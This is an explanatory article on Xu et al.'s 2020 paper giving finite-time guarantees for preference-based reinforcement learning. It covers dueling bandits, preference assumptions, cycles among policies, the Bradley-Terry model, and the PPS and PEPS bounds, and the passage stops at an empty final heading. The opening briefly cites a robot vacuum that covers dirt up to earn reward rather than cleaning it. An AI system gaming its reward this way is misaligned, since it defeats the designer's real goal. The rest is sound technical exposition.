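# The first finite-time guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning (Xu et al. 2020)

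## Learning a policy from comparisons instead of rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, tries out actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and writing the rule that produces it is often the hard part for the designer. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. The survey also mentions cancer treatment, where a patient's death ought to carry an infinite penalty. The usual algorithms cannot handle infinite numbers, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one.

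Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) uses comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A judge, usually a person, looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner has to find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) from these choices alone. By 2020 researchers had used the idea in robot teaching, game playing and clinical trials, with very little theory behind it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, showed that a learner can do this efficiently, with a guarantee that holds after a finite amount of data, provided the comparisons track the hidden reward closely enough. They released the paper as a preprint in June 2020 and presented it that December as a spotlight talk at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

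### The decision problem and the query

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. At each step, the agent in state s picks an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π fixes which action to take in each state at each step. Running π for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions, with total reward r(τ). The value v_π(s) is the average total reward π earns from state s onward.

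A delivery robot, for example, might have episodes of two steps. It starts at the depot and takes either the lift or the ramp upstairs. The lift gets it there on time with probability 0.8 and late otherwise; the ramp always makes it late. Upstairs, it can ring the bell or leave the parcel at the door. Leaving the parcel earns a reward of 0.5. Ringing earns 0.9 if the robot is on time but 0.4 if it is late, because the customer is then in a meeting. The trip up earns nothing. There are three states (depot, upstairs on time, upstairs late) with two actions in each. The best policy is to take the lift, ring if on time and leave the parcel if late. Its value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

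In PbRL the learner never sees those rewards. It sees which states the robot passes through, and it can request comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Each comparison returns one bit, which indicates whether τ or τ′ won. The probability of each result depends on r(τ) and r(τ′), but the bit is noisy, so the worse trajectory can win. The preference margin φ(τ, τ′) is the probability that τ wins, minus one half, so 0 means a coin flip and ½ means τ is certain to win. Xu and colleagues also let the learner submit partial trajectories, as long as both run from the same step to the end of the episode. The learner can then compare ringing with leaving the parcel after a late arrival, without the judge having to consider the trip up. Their algorithms rely on partial trajectories throughout.

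A comparison between two trajectories gives the learner only one bit. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this bit carries no explicit information about which actions made the difference. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats preferences as a weaker version of an already limited signal, the total reward of each episode. A designer could ask the judge about single actions instead, but Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the judge would then have to know how each action turns out in the long run, whereas a trajectory shows the outcome.

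The robot's problem is easy to solve backwards when the rewards are known. Value iteration starts at the last step, computes the reward plus the expected value of the next state for each state and action, keeps the best action, and moves one step earlier. Q-learning learns the same quantities from experience. After each action, it moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. Both algorithms need r(s, a), which comparisons do not determine. Adding 0.05 to every reward in the example raises the total reward of every full trajectory by 0.1, but the differences between trajectories stay the same, and so do the judge's answers. The best policy is also unchanged, but the values that these algorithms pass from step to step do change, so comparisons cannot provide an unbiased estimate of them.

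A learner can get round this by fitting a reward function that explains the comparisons and then optimising it, as most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does today. Xu and colleagues instead learn a policy without estimating the task's reward.

### Dueling bandits

With a single state and a single step, preference-based reinforcement learning becomes a dueling bandit problem, which has a much older theory. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a learner faced with K options, called "arms". For each pair of arms, there is a fixed, unknown probability that the first beats the second. In each round, the learner picks a pair and sees which arm wins.

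The number of rounds needed depends on the margins. If one arm beats another with probability ½ + Δ, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about ln(2/δ)/(2Δ²) comparisons are enough to tell which is better with an error probability of at most δ. For δ = 0.05, that is 185 comparisons at a margin of 0.1 and about 18,400 at a margin of 0.01. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many comparisons, which explains the 1/ε² in many bounds. At a margin of exactly zero, no number of comparisons can separate the arms, so a sensible algorithm aims for an arm that is nearly unbeaten.

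Xu and colleagues build on algorithms that do this with a guarantee. They call a dueling bandit algorithm (ε, δ)-correct if, for any K arms, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stops within a known budget of comparisons and returns an arm that beats each of the others with probability at least ½ − ε. They write the budget as Ψ·ε^(−α), where Ψ is polynomial in K, log(1/ε) and log(1/δ), and α is at least 1. For standard algorithms α is 2, for the reason just given. Here ε is measured in probability of winning, not in reward. The paper's Assumption 1 connects the two by requiring that a policy of higher value beat one of lower value by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value.

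Treating every policy as an arm of a dueling bandit is practical only when there are few policies. It would work for the robot, which has 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. With 20 states and three actions, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and even the best dueling bandit algorithms need comparisons in proportion to the number of arms. An efficient method has to exploit the fact that a policy consists of separate choices in separate states. Xu and colleagues do this by running a small dueling bandit in each state, with the actions as arms.

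PbRL is harder than a collection of small bandits for two reasons. The judge compares sums of rewards, so a good action can lose because of bad luck or a bad choice later in the episode. The learner also cannot choose which states it reaches. Suppose it is learning what the robot should do when it arrives upstairs late. The lift produces a late arrival one time in five, so a single comparison between two late arrivals takes ten lift rides on average. The ramp produces one every time, but the learner has to discover that first. A simulator that can start the robot in any state removes this second difficulty. The paper presents Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) for when such a simulator is available, and Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) for when it is not.

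### The target, the two costs and the conventions

The learner's task is to output an ε-optimal policy. Write s₀ for the starting state, v*(s₀) for the best achievable value and π̂ for the policy that the algorithm returns. The requirement is

v*(s₀) − v_π̂(s₀) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Xu and colleagues print the difference the wrong way round, as v_π̂(s₀) − v*(s₀) ≤ ε, which every policy satisfies because none has a higher value than the best. This is only a slip, and their proofs bound the correct quantity, v*(s₀) − v_π̂(s₀). An ε-optimal policy may still contain wrong choices. For example, a robot that takes the lift and always rings makes a mistake whenever it is late, but its value is 0.80, within 0.02 of the best, because it is rarely late and the mistake does little harm. This leniency matters a good deal for exploration, because a learner can neglect states that no policy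 is likely to reach.

The paper counts environment steps and comparisons separately. Step complexity is the number of steps sufficient to find an ε-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ, and comparison complexity is the number of comparisons sufficient to do so. Steps come from running the agent and comparisons come from paid human workers, and Xu and colleagues expect comparisons to be more expensive. Novoseller and colleagues, however, had in mind work with robots and people where a trial is as expensive as a judgement. Separate counts let users decide how to weigh steps against comparisons, and they allow for algorithms that use fewer of one but more of the other.

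Two conventions affect how to read any bound in the paper. The first is that rewards are never negative and the value from any state lies between 0 and 1, however long the episode. An ε of 0.05 therefore means five per cent of the largest possible value. Many other authors let each step earn up to 1, so the total over an episode of H steps can reach H. An error of ε on their scale is ε/H on this one, so a bound that grows as 1/ε² gains a factor of H² when converted to their scale.

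The second convention is that each state belongs to only one step, so the state space splits into H separate sets, and S is their total size. On a grid where the agent can only move right or down, this doesn't increase S, because the cell already determines the step. If the agent can move back and forth over 16 cells for ten steps, S may be as large as 160. Novoseller and colleagues, by contrast, let the same states recur at every step, so they count up to A^(SH) deterministic policies where Xu and colleagues would count A^S.

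A NeurIPS reviewer of *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) questioned both conventions and suspected that the second made the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning unfair. The suspicion is reasonable, because if the same places can recur at every step, a bound that grows with S² gains an extra factor of H² when restated in terms of places. Neither convention makes a theorem wrong, but readers have to convert these bounds before comparing them with another paper's.

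### In what sense the result came first

Xu and colleagues describe their PbRL algorithm as the first with finite-time guarantees. They name one earlier algorithm with any provable guarantee, Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) by Novoseller and colleagues.

DPS keeps one probability distribution over the transition probabilities and another over the hidden rewards. In each round it samples two MDPs from these distributions and computes the best policy for each by value iteration. It runs both policies, receives a preference between the two trajectories, and updates the distributions by Bayes' rule. Novoseller and colleagues analysed the version that infers rewards by linear regression, assuming that the margin between two trajectories is exactly proportional to the difference in their total reward. They proved that the expected regret over T steps, meaning the reward lost during training compared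 with acting optimally from the start, approaches a rate of S√(2AT log A). Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step approaches zero.

The guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes only the limit as T goes to infinity and is compatible with any behaviour over the first million episodes. A finite-time guarantee gives a formula in S, A, H, ε and δ for a number of steps and comparisons that is enough, up to constant factors. This makes it much more useful to someone with a labelling budget.

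The DPS proof is weakest in how it handles transition probabilities. If the learner knew them in advance, the argument would give a finite-time bound, as Novoseller and colleagues note. When the learner has to estimate them, the proof shows only that the estimates eventually converge, not how fast. Novoseller and colleagues defended this on practical grounds, arguing that the learner observes transitions directly but has to infer rewards from single bits, so the transition estimates should converge long before the reward estimates. In their simulations, DPS did compete well with an algorithm that saw the true rewards. Xu and colleagues replied that convergence could take a time exponential in H. The practical defence is plausible for small problems, but it gives no bound, and Novoseller and colleagues listed finite-time guarantees as future work.

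Besides DPS, other earlier work also had proofs. In 2014, *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, gave a finite-sample bound on the number of runs needed to pick the best few policies from a fixed list by comparing their trajectories. The bound grows as the inverse square of the narrowest margin. But the best policies there are the ones that beat the most others on the list, which may not have the highest hidden reward, and the method does not explore an unknown MDP state by state. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), which Xu and colleagues cite as an application, also contains regret bounds, for a setting where the user returns a somewhat better trajectory than the one the robot proposed.

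The paper's claim to be first therefore holds, but more narrowly than the paper states it. Xu and colleagues were the first to bound both the number of steps and the number of comparisons sufficient to find a policy with nearly maximal hidden reward in an unknown MDP. In a 2024 review, Abdelkareem and colleagues still listed Xu et al.'s algorithm as the only one with finite-sample guarantees of this kind, although other groups had published such bounds by then. The guarantee doesn't cover regret, so a learner can meet it by outputting a good policy at the end, even if it behaves terribly throughout training. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) later proved finite-time regret bounds in *Dueling RL*, for both known and unknown transition probabilities.

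## When comparisons identify the best policy

When transitions are random, a policy can win most of its duels and still have a low value, because a duel shows only which of two episodes went better, not by how much. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the value of the second, but it loses nine duels out of ten if the judge makes no mistakes.

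### A cycle among three policies

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that policies can beat one another in a cycle, even with an error-free judge. The proof uses a two-step MDP. In the starting state, the agent chooses among three actions, which lead to five states. Its reward depends only on which state it reaches, so only a policy's first action matters.

| Policy | Reward | Value | Error-free duels |
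|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | beats π₂ 52% of the time |
| π₁ | always 0.02 | 0.02 | beats π₀ 80% of the time |
| π₂ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | beats π₁ 60% of the time |

π₁ beats π₀ whenever π₀ earns only 0.01, and π₂ beats π₁ whenever it earns 0.5. π₀ beats π₂ if it earns 1, which has probability 0.2, or if it earns 0.01 while π₂ earns nothing, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The three margins are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. A NeurIPS reviewer recognised the pattern from non-transitive dice, which are sets of dice where each one beats the next more often than not and the last beats the first.

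The best policy, π₂, loses to π₀, and more data would not help. An error-free judge reveals only the order of the rewards, here 1 > 0.5 > 0.02 > 0.01 > 0. If the 0.5 were 0.3, π₂ would be worth 0.18 and π₀ would be the best policy, but every comparison would come out the same, so no algorithm could tell the two problems apart.

Xu and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that assumptions about preferences between trajectories cannot lead to a unique solution. Their Proposition 1 covers only error-free comparisons, and their Proposition 2 contains a condition on trajectories that does lead to one.

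### Assumption 1

The paper's main condition concerns policies. Let φ_s(π, π′) be the probability that a random trajectory of π from state s beats a random trajectory of π′ from the same state, minus one half. Assumption 1 requires a constant C₀ > 0 such that, for every state s and any two policies with v_π(s) > v_π′(s),

φ_s(π, π′) ≥ C₀ · (v_π(s) − v_π′(s)).

The right-hand side is positive whenever π has the higher value, so the value-maximising policy beats every worse policy. This makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. Xu and colleagues call this winner unique, which is true except for ties. For example, two optimal policies that differ only in states they never reach produce the same trajectories, so neither beats the other, but either is a correct answer.

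By the same inequality, a small margin implies a small loss of value. Suppose the dueling bandit returns a policy that loses to the best one by a margin of 0.01. If C₀ is 0.25, the returned policy is at most 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 below the best in value. The cycle above violates the assumption for any C₀, because π₂ is worth 0.092 more than π₀ but its margin against π₀ is −0.02.

Some dueling bandit algorithms need two further properties. For three policies π, π′ and π″, in decreasing order of value from s, these are

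- strong stochastic transitivity: φ_s(π, π″) ≥ max{φ_s(π, π′), φ_s(π′, π″)};
- the stochastic triangle inequality: φ_s(π, π″) ≤ φ_s(π, π′) + φ_s(π′, π″).

If π beats π′ by 0.1 and π′ beats π″ by 0.1, transitivity requires π to beat π″ by at least 0.1, and the triangle inequality requires that margin to be at most 0.2. Assumption 1 implies neither property. If the three policies have values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and C₀ = 0.5, the assumption requires only margins of at least 0.05 between neighbours and 0.1 between the best and the worst. It would allow margins of 0.3 between neighbours and 0.1 between the best and the worst, which violates transitivity, or 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, which violates the triangle inequality.

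PPS and PEPS do not themselves depend on these properties, but the dueling algorithms inside them may. OPT-Maximize, which gives the paper its lowest comparison counts, needs strong stochastic transitivity, and Beat-the-Mean needs both. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) presents an algorithm that needs only a Condorcet winner, and gives evidence from 64 programs that rank search results that cycles often rule out a complete ordering. An arm outside the cycle can still be a Condorcet winner. According to the same paper, Beat-the-Mean can go wrong if its user assumes more transitivity than there is. It may then pick the arm with the best average record against the others, even though another arm beats every opponent.

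### Two cases where the assumption holds

Proposition 2 gives two conditions, each of which implies Assumption 1 and both transitivity properties. The first is that the margin between any two trajectories is proportional to their difference in reward, φ(τ, τ′) = C′ · (r(τ) − r(τ′)). The proof takes the average over the random trajectories of both policies and uses linearity of expectation:

φ_s(π, π′) = E[φ(τ, τ′)] = C′ · E[r(τ) − r(τ′)] = C′ · (v_π(s) − v_π′(s)).

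Assumption 1 therefore holds with C₀ = C′. It is more general than this linear relation, which Novoseller and colleagues used for DPS, because it allows the margin to exceed the linear value. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, found the same agreement when the judge compares state-action pairs. If the margin there is the difference in reward, the policies that win on average are exactly those with the highest average reward.

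The cycle in Proposition 1 disappears with a linear judge. When C′ = ½, the largest possible value for total rewards between 0 and 1, π₂ beats π₀ 54.6% of the time and π₁ 64% of the time, and π₀ beats π₁ 59.4% of the time, in agreement with their values. The linear judge makes many mistakes, but fewer when the difference in total reward is large, so its error rate carries information about the size of the difference that an error-free judge doesn't provide.

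The second condition is that transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability, ½ + m, for some m between 0 and ½. Each policy then produces only one trajectory, so the better policy wins by a margin of exactly m. Values differ by at most 1, so C₀ = m satisfies the assumption. An error-free judge is the case m = ½, so it also satisfies the assumption when transitions are deterministic.

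Chance can also come from the policy itself. Xu and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and say in a footnote that their results extend easily to random ones, but this second case does not. A policy that randomises between a very good trajectory and a poor one can, like π₀, lose most of its duels to a policy of lower value.

### Two readings of the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which most RLHF systems use, turns a difference in reward into a probability through the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A trajectory τ beats τ′ with probability

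σ((r(τ) − r(τ′))/c).

The constant c sets the amount of noise. The judge makes almost no errors when c is small, but as c grows large its choices become nearly random, and the probability that it picks the better option exceeds one half by only a small amount, which is nearly linear in the difference.

Xu and colleagues state that Assumption 1 holds under this model. This is correct if the model applies to policy values, so that φ_s(π, π′) = σ((v_π(s) − v_π′(s))/c) − ½. The curve bends downwards for positive differences, so between 0 and 1 it lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. The slope of that line, σ(1/c) − ½, can serve as C₀, and is about 0.23 for c = 1.

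A judge, however, watches trajectories. If the model applies to these, the margin between two policies is an average of points on the curve, and the assumption can fail. Xu and colleagues gave an example in their reply to the reviewers. One policy earns 0.501 for certain. The other earns 0.75 with probability ⅔ and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.5. At c = 1, the better policy wins with probability

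⅔ · σ(−0.249) + ⅓ · σ(0.501) ≈ ⅔ × 0.4381 + ⅓ × 0.6227 ≈ 0.4996.

At c = 0.1, the steady policy's chance of winning a comparison falls to about 38%. It is behind by 0.249 in two episodes out of three and ahead by 0.501 in the third, so on average it is slightly ahead. But the logistic curve flattens large differences, so the two small losses outweigh the one large win.

How much this matters depends on the noise. At c = 1, the steady policy needs to earn only about 0.503 to start winning, so a learner that relied on the duels would lose very little. At c = 0.1 it needs about 0.64, so a policy worth 0.5 can beat one worth 0.63. At c = 0.001, one of the two settings in the paper's experiments, the cycle from Proposition 1 reappears with almost the same percentages. So Assumption 1 may not have held in the experiments on MDPs with random transitions.

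Later papers give similar examples. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) compare a safe action that always earns 1 with a risky action that earns D with probability 1/D and just under 1 otherwise. For D = 10, the risky action earns almost 1.9 on average but loses nine out of ten error-free duels, although it wins if the judge compares large enough batches of trajectories. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example that uses the Bradley-Terry model. Three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the learner may choose only from a restricted set of policies. A policy that mixes the first two responses in the ratio 2:1 has an average reward of 0.73, against 0.69 for the third response, but the third response wins 50.5% of the duels. Without the restriction, the learner could always pick the second response,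 which has the highest reward and usually beats either of the others. Random transitions restrict an agent similarly, because it cannot choose to have only lucky episodes.

The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. Xu and colleagues conjectured that Proposition 1 holds whenever this function is non-linear. The part about better policies losing has a short proof. If the link is not linear, the margin per unit of reward is smaller at some difference x than at another difference y. Suppose one policy always earns a fixed amount, and another earns either x less or y more than that, with probabilities that make their values equal. The fixed policy then loses more than half of its duels. A slight change in the probabilities can make it the better policy while it still loses more than half, which cannot happen with a linear link.

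The conjecture does not hold for cycles when total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin is ½ · sin(r(τ) − r(τ′)), which is not linear. Since sin(x − y) = sin x cos y − cos x sin y, one policy beats another exactly when it has the higher ratio of E[sin r(τ)] to E[cos r(τ)]. This ratio ranks all policies in a single order, so they cannot form a cycle, though the top policy may not have the highest value.

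Xu and colleagues also told the reviewers that the best policy is impossible to recover if trajectory preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. That is true only of a learner that counts wins, because counting wins discards information contained in the preference probabilities. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a learner can instead fit the reward differences inside the logistic curve and then optimise the fitted differences.

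### Whether real judges satisfy the assumption

Two NeurIPS reviewers objected that Assumption 1 is too strong. One thought decades of behavioural economics had made it clear that real people will not satisfy it, and asked for a wider family of preference models and an analysis of what happens to the bounds when the assumption fails. The other argued that someone whose preferences never rank a bad policy above a good one could probably have written a good reward function instead.

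Xu and colleagues answered that the second reviewer had misunderstood. The margin φ_s already averages over randomness in the transitions and noise in the judgements, so a good policy may lose many duels and a judge may get many comparisons wrong, provided the better policy wins often enough overall. They told the first reviewer that the relation need not be linear, as long as the margin between policies grows at least in proportion to the difference in value. They left to future work the case where the assumption holds only approximately.

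The reply describes the assumption correctly but does not show that it is mild, because averaging itself can cause violations. The judge in Proposition 1 never makes a mistake and still violates the assumption. The same judge would satisfy it in an environment with deterministic transitions. The assumption therefore depends on both the judge and the environment, so experiments on human judgement alone could not confirm it. Comparisons cannot confirm it either, since it refers to hidden values, although a cycle of preferences among policies would refute it.

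There may also be no hidden reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a judge who compares robots on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Such preferences can form a cycle between single outcomes, even without randomness. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues note in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) that the same can happen when the comparisons come from a population of users, even if each user is consistent. "The best policy" then needs a definition that does not rely on reward.

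### The von Neumann winner

The reviewer who raised the behavioural evidence suggested such a definition, the von Neumann winner, which Dudík and colleagues had introduced. It is a random mixture of options that no option beats with probability above one half. For policies, it consists of probabilities w(π) such that, for every policy π′,

Σ_π w(π) · φ(π, π′) ≥ 0.

A von Neumann winner always exists. Suppose two players each choose a policy, or a mixture of policies, without seeing the other's choice. The first player's score is the margin φ between the two choices, and the second player's score is the negative of that margin. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, each player has a mixture that secures the value of the game whatever the opponent does. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and a mixture that secures at least zero is a von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, it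 is the only von Neumann winner.

The cycle in Proposition 1 works like rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, and each policy's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. This gives weights of 0.1 for π₀, 0.02 for π₁ and 0.3 for π₂. Dividing by their sum, 0.42, gives probabilities of about 24%, 5% and 71%. Against π₀, for example, the mixture gains 0.02 × 0.3 when it plays π₁ and loses 0.3 × 0.02 when it plays π₂, so it breaks even, and the same happens against the other two. Its value is

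0.238 × 0.208 + 0.048 × 0.02 + 0.714 × 0.30 ≈ 0.265,

compared with 0.30 for π₂ alone.

Xu and colleagues called the suggestion an interesting direction for future work, but replied that the mixture ranges over exponentially many policies and could be exponentially hard to find. For preferences over state-action pairs, Colaço Carr and colleagues later proved that, under a standard condition on the transitions, a linear program finds an optimal policy of this kind in polynomial time, even though there are exponentially many policies.

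The reviewer had also argued that the absence of a Condorcet winner could not justify Assumption 1 unless the von Neumann winner had a poor value. In the cycle, the von Neumann winner's value is only about 12% below the best. But in the paper's first example, its value is only a tenth of that of the policy it beats. The policy that always earns 0.01 is the only von Neumann winner there because it wins nine duels out of ten.

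## The two algorithms and how many comparisons and steps they need

PPS and PEPS both run a small dueling bandit in each state, and differ in how the learner gets to the state.

### PPS: policy search with a simulator

PPS works backwards from the last step, running one dueling bandit over the actions in each state. When the bandit selects actions a and a′ to compare, PPS starts the simulator in that state twice, takes a the first time and a′ the second, and both times follows the policy already learned for the later steps. The judge then compares the two partial trajectories. The bandit's eventual winner becomes the policy's action in that state.

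The delivery robot example shows why the order matters. PPS first learns to ring when on time and to leave the parcel when late. The lift is then worth 0.82 and the ramp 0.5, so the lift is more likely to win the duel at the depot. If PPS had started at the depot, with a provisional rule of always leaving the parcel, both routes would have been worth 0.5 and equally likely to win.

Xu and colleagues set the bandit's accuracy to C₀ε/H. By Assumption 1, an action that loses to the best one by a margin of at most C₀ε/H costs at most ε/H in value. The performance difference lemma then adds up these losses over an episode:

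v*(s₀) − v_π̂(s₀) = Σ_h E[v(s_h; π* at step h, then π̂) − v(s_h; π̂)],

where s_h is a random state that the optimal policy π* visits at step h. To see why this holds, start with the learned policy π̂ and replace its choices by those of π*, one step at a time from the first step onwards. Each replacement changes the value by one term of the sum, and after H replacements the policy is π*. A robot that takes the lift and always rings makes no mistake at the depot. Upstairs it loses 0.1 whenever it is late, which happens one time in five under π*, so the sum is 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, the difference between 0.82 and 0.80.

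When followed by the learned continuation, the optimal policy's action cannot do better than the best action, and the bandit's choice is within ε/H of that best action. Each of the H terms is therefore at most ε/H, so the total is at most ε. This bound is Theorem 3, and it holds for any correct dueling bandit algorithm.

Corollary 4 uses OPT-Maximize, an algorithm from *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues). Under strong stochastic transitivity, it finds a nearly unbeaten arm among K arms with about K/ε² comparisons, which matches the lower bound. With A actions and an accuracy of order ε/H, each state needs about AH²/ε² comparisons, so all S states need H²SA/ε². Each comparison takes two trajectories of at most H steps, which gives H³SA/ε² simulator steps. These formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

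The omitted factors are large. For S = 100, A = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10⁷ comparisons. When the permitted error probability is as small as PPS requires here, OPT-Maximize simply keeps a current champion and compares each remaining action with it (2/ε₁²) · ln(2A/δ₁) times, where ε₁ is the accuracy and δ₁ the error probability for one state. With C₀ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about three billion comparisons in total. The user also has to know C₀, or a lower bound on it, to set the accuracy.

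### PEPS: getting to the state first

Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before it can hold a duel there. PEPS therefore uses an artificial reward, equal to 1 in the target state and 0 elsewhere. Each state belongs to only one step, so a policy's value under this reward is its probability of reaching the target. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this probability because the learner assigns the reward itself.

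Xu and colleagues use EULER, an algorithm from Zanette and Brunskill's *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019). EULER estimates each action's value optimistically, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and follows the policy that looks best on these estimates. PEPS processes the states in the same backward order as PPS and gives EULER N₀ episodes to reach each target state. Whenever an episode reaches the target, the dueling bandit plays one of its two actions and then continues with the learned policy. After two arrivals, the judge compares the two episodes from the target state onward.

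Some states may be almost impossible to reach. Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches s. PEPS has no guarantee for states with μ(s) below ε/(2S). There are at most S such states, so the optimal policy reaches one with probability at most ε/2, and a bad choice there lowers the value by at most 1. The total loss from these states is therefore at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for errors in the remaining states. For example, if the lift traps the robot once in a thousand rides, even the worst behaviour in the trapped state lowers the robot's value by no more than 0.001.

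For the remaining states, the proof has to show that EULER arrives often enough. Its regret under the artificial reward is the number of visits it misses compared with the best policy for reaching s. Up to logarithms, Zanette and Brunskill's bound on this shortfall is

√(μ(s)·SAH·N₀) + S²AH².

The factor μ(s) under the root makes the bound tighter for rare states. Without it, the first term would require N₀ to grow as 1/μ(s)² instead of 1/μ(s), which is 2,000 times larger at the example's threshold of μ(s) = 0.0005. The second term is fixed, and N₀ has to be of order S³AH²/ε to keep that term well below μ(s)N₀ when μ(s) is as small as ε/(2S). EULER then reaches every relevant state at least half as often as the best policy would. Repeating this for S states, with H steps per episode, takes S⁴AH³/ε steps, a term that appears in both of the paper's bounds for PEPS.

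Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same artificial reward with EULER and also ignored hard-to-reach states. Their algorithm collects a dataset from which a learner can later compute a good policy for any given reward function. In PbRL nobody supplies that function, so PEPS uses its visits to states to hold duels between actions. A later algorithm by Zhang and colleagues also duels actions and then follows the learned policy, but its judge compares batches of trajectories.

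### Comparisons against steps

In her 2021 talk *Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Aarti Singh presented the paper's two bounds as two ways of distributing the allowed error across states.

The simpler way is to require the same accuracy, of order ε/H, in every relevant state (Theorem 5). Corollary 6 gives the result for OPT-Maximize. Each state needs the same AH²/ε² comparisons as in PPS, and the bandit stops once it has them. But the relevant state that is hardest to reach is visited only once in about 2S/ε episodes, so N₀ must include a term SAH²/ε³, and the total number of steps must include a term H³S²A/ε³.

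The alternative is to demand less accuracy in states that are harder to reach, since mistakes there matter less (Theorem 7). For a bandit whose cost grows as 1/ε², the permitted loss of value in state s is

ε_s = ε / (2√(μ(s)·SH)).

In the example, the uniform rule permits a loss of 0.005 in every state. The weighted rule permits 0.05 in a state reachable with probability 0.001, but only about 0.0016 in one that the learner can always reach. The expected loss is still at most ε/2. The optimal policy reaches s with probability P*(s) ≤ μ(s), so the sum of P*(s)·ε_s is at most ε/(2√(SH)) times the sum of √P*(s). That sum is at most √(SH), because the probabilities P*(s) add up to H.

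A state visited a tenth as often now needs only a tenth as many comparisons, so N₀ = HSA/ε² episodes, plus the episodes EULER needs to start up, are enough for every state. But the learner doesn't know μ(s), so it can't set the bandit's target accuracy. Corollary 8 therefore uses Beat-the-Mean, which works with any number of comparisons.

The table gives all the bounds without constants and logarithmic factors, and their values at S = 100, A = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

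| | Comparisons | Steps | Example: comparisons | Example: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPS (Corollary 4) | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² | 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
| PEPS, uniform accuracy (Corollary 6) | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε | 10⁷ | 10¹¹ + 10¹³ |
| PEPS, weighted accuracy (Corollary 8) | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε | 10⁸ | 10⁹ + 10¹³ |
| Lower bounds | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |

Xu and colleagues compare only the leading terms, by which weighted accuracy needs fewer steps by a factor of H/ε but more comparisons by a factor of S/H. In the example, it needs ten times as many comparisons and almost as many steps, because EULER's 10¹³ start-up steps dominate the total in both versions. The start-up steps continue to dominate until ε falls below 1/S = 0.01 with uniform accuracy, and below 1/(S²H) = 0.00001 with weighted accuracy. At ε = 0.001, weighted accuracy does reduce the steps substantially, from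 about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁵, but the comparisons then number 10¹¹ with uniform accuracy and 10¹² with weighted. For most practical purposes, the uniform version is the better choice.

The comparison count in Theorem 7 also omits a term. The bandit in that version never stops early, so every second arrival produces a comparison, and the proof bounds the total by S·N₀. But N₀ includes the start-up episodes, which add S⁴AH²/ε comparisons that the theorem leaves out. In the example, these could raise the total from 10⁸ to 10¹². This is easy to fix by capping the comparisons at each state, since no state needs more than about HSA/ε².

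The paper's appendix contains a variant, PEPS2, that avoids the problem by separating exploration from comparison. In the first phase, the learner uses EULER to learn a policy for reaching each state, then runs that policy repeatedly to estimate μ(s). In the second phase, it uses these policies to reach the states and sets each bandit's target accuracy based on the estimate. Theorem 9 therefore allows any dueling bandit algorithm, and choosing OPT-Maximize removes the need for the triangle inequality, which Beat-the-Mean requires. Corollary 10 gives the same rates as Corollary 8 with slightly better logarithmic factors, but it omits the roughly HS³/ε² steps spent estimating μ(s), which can matter when S is larger than HA and ε is very small.

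### How far from the best possible

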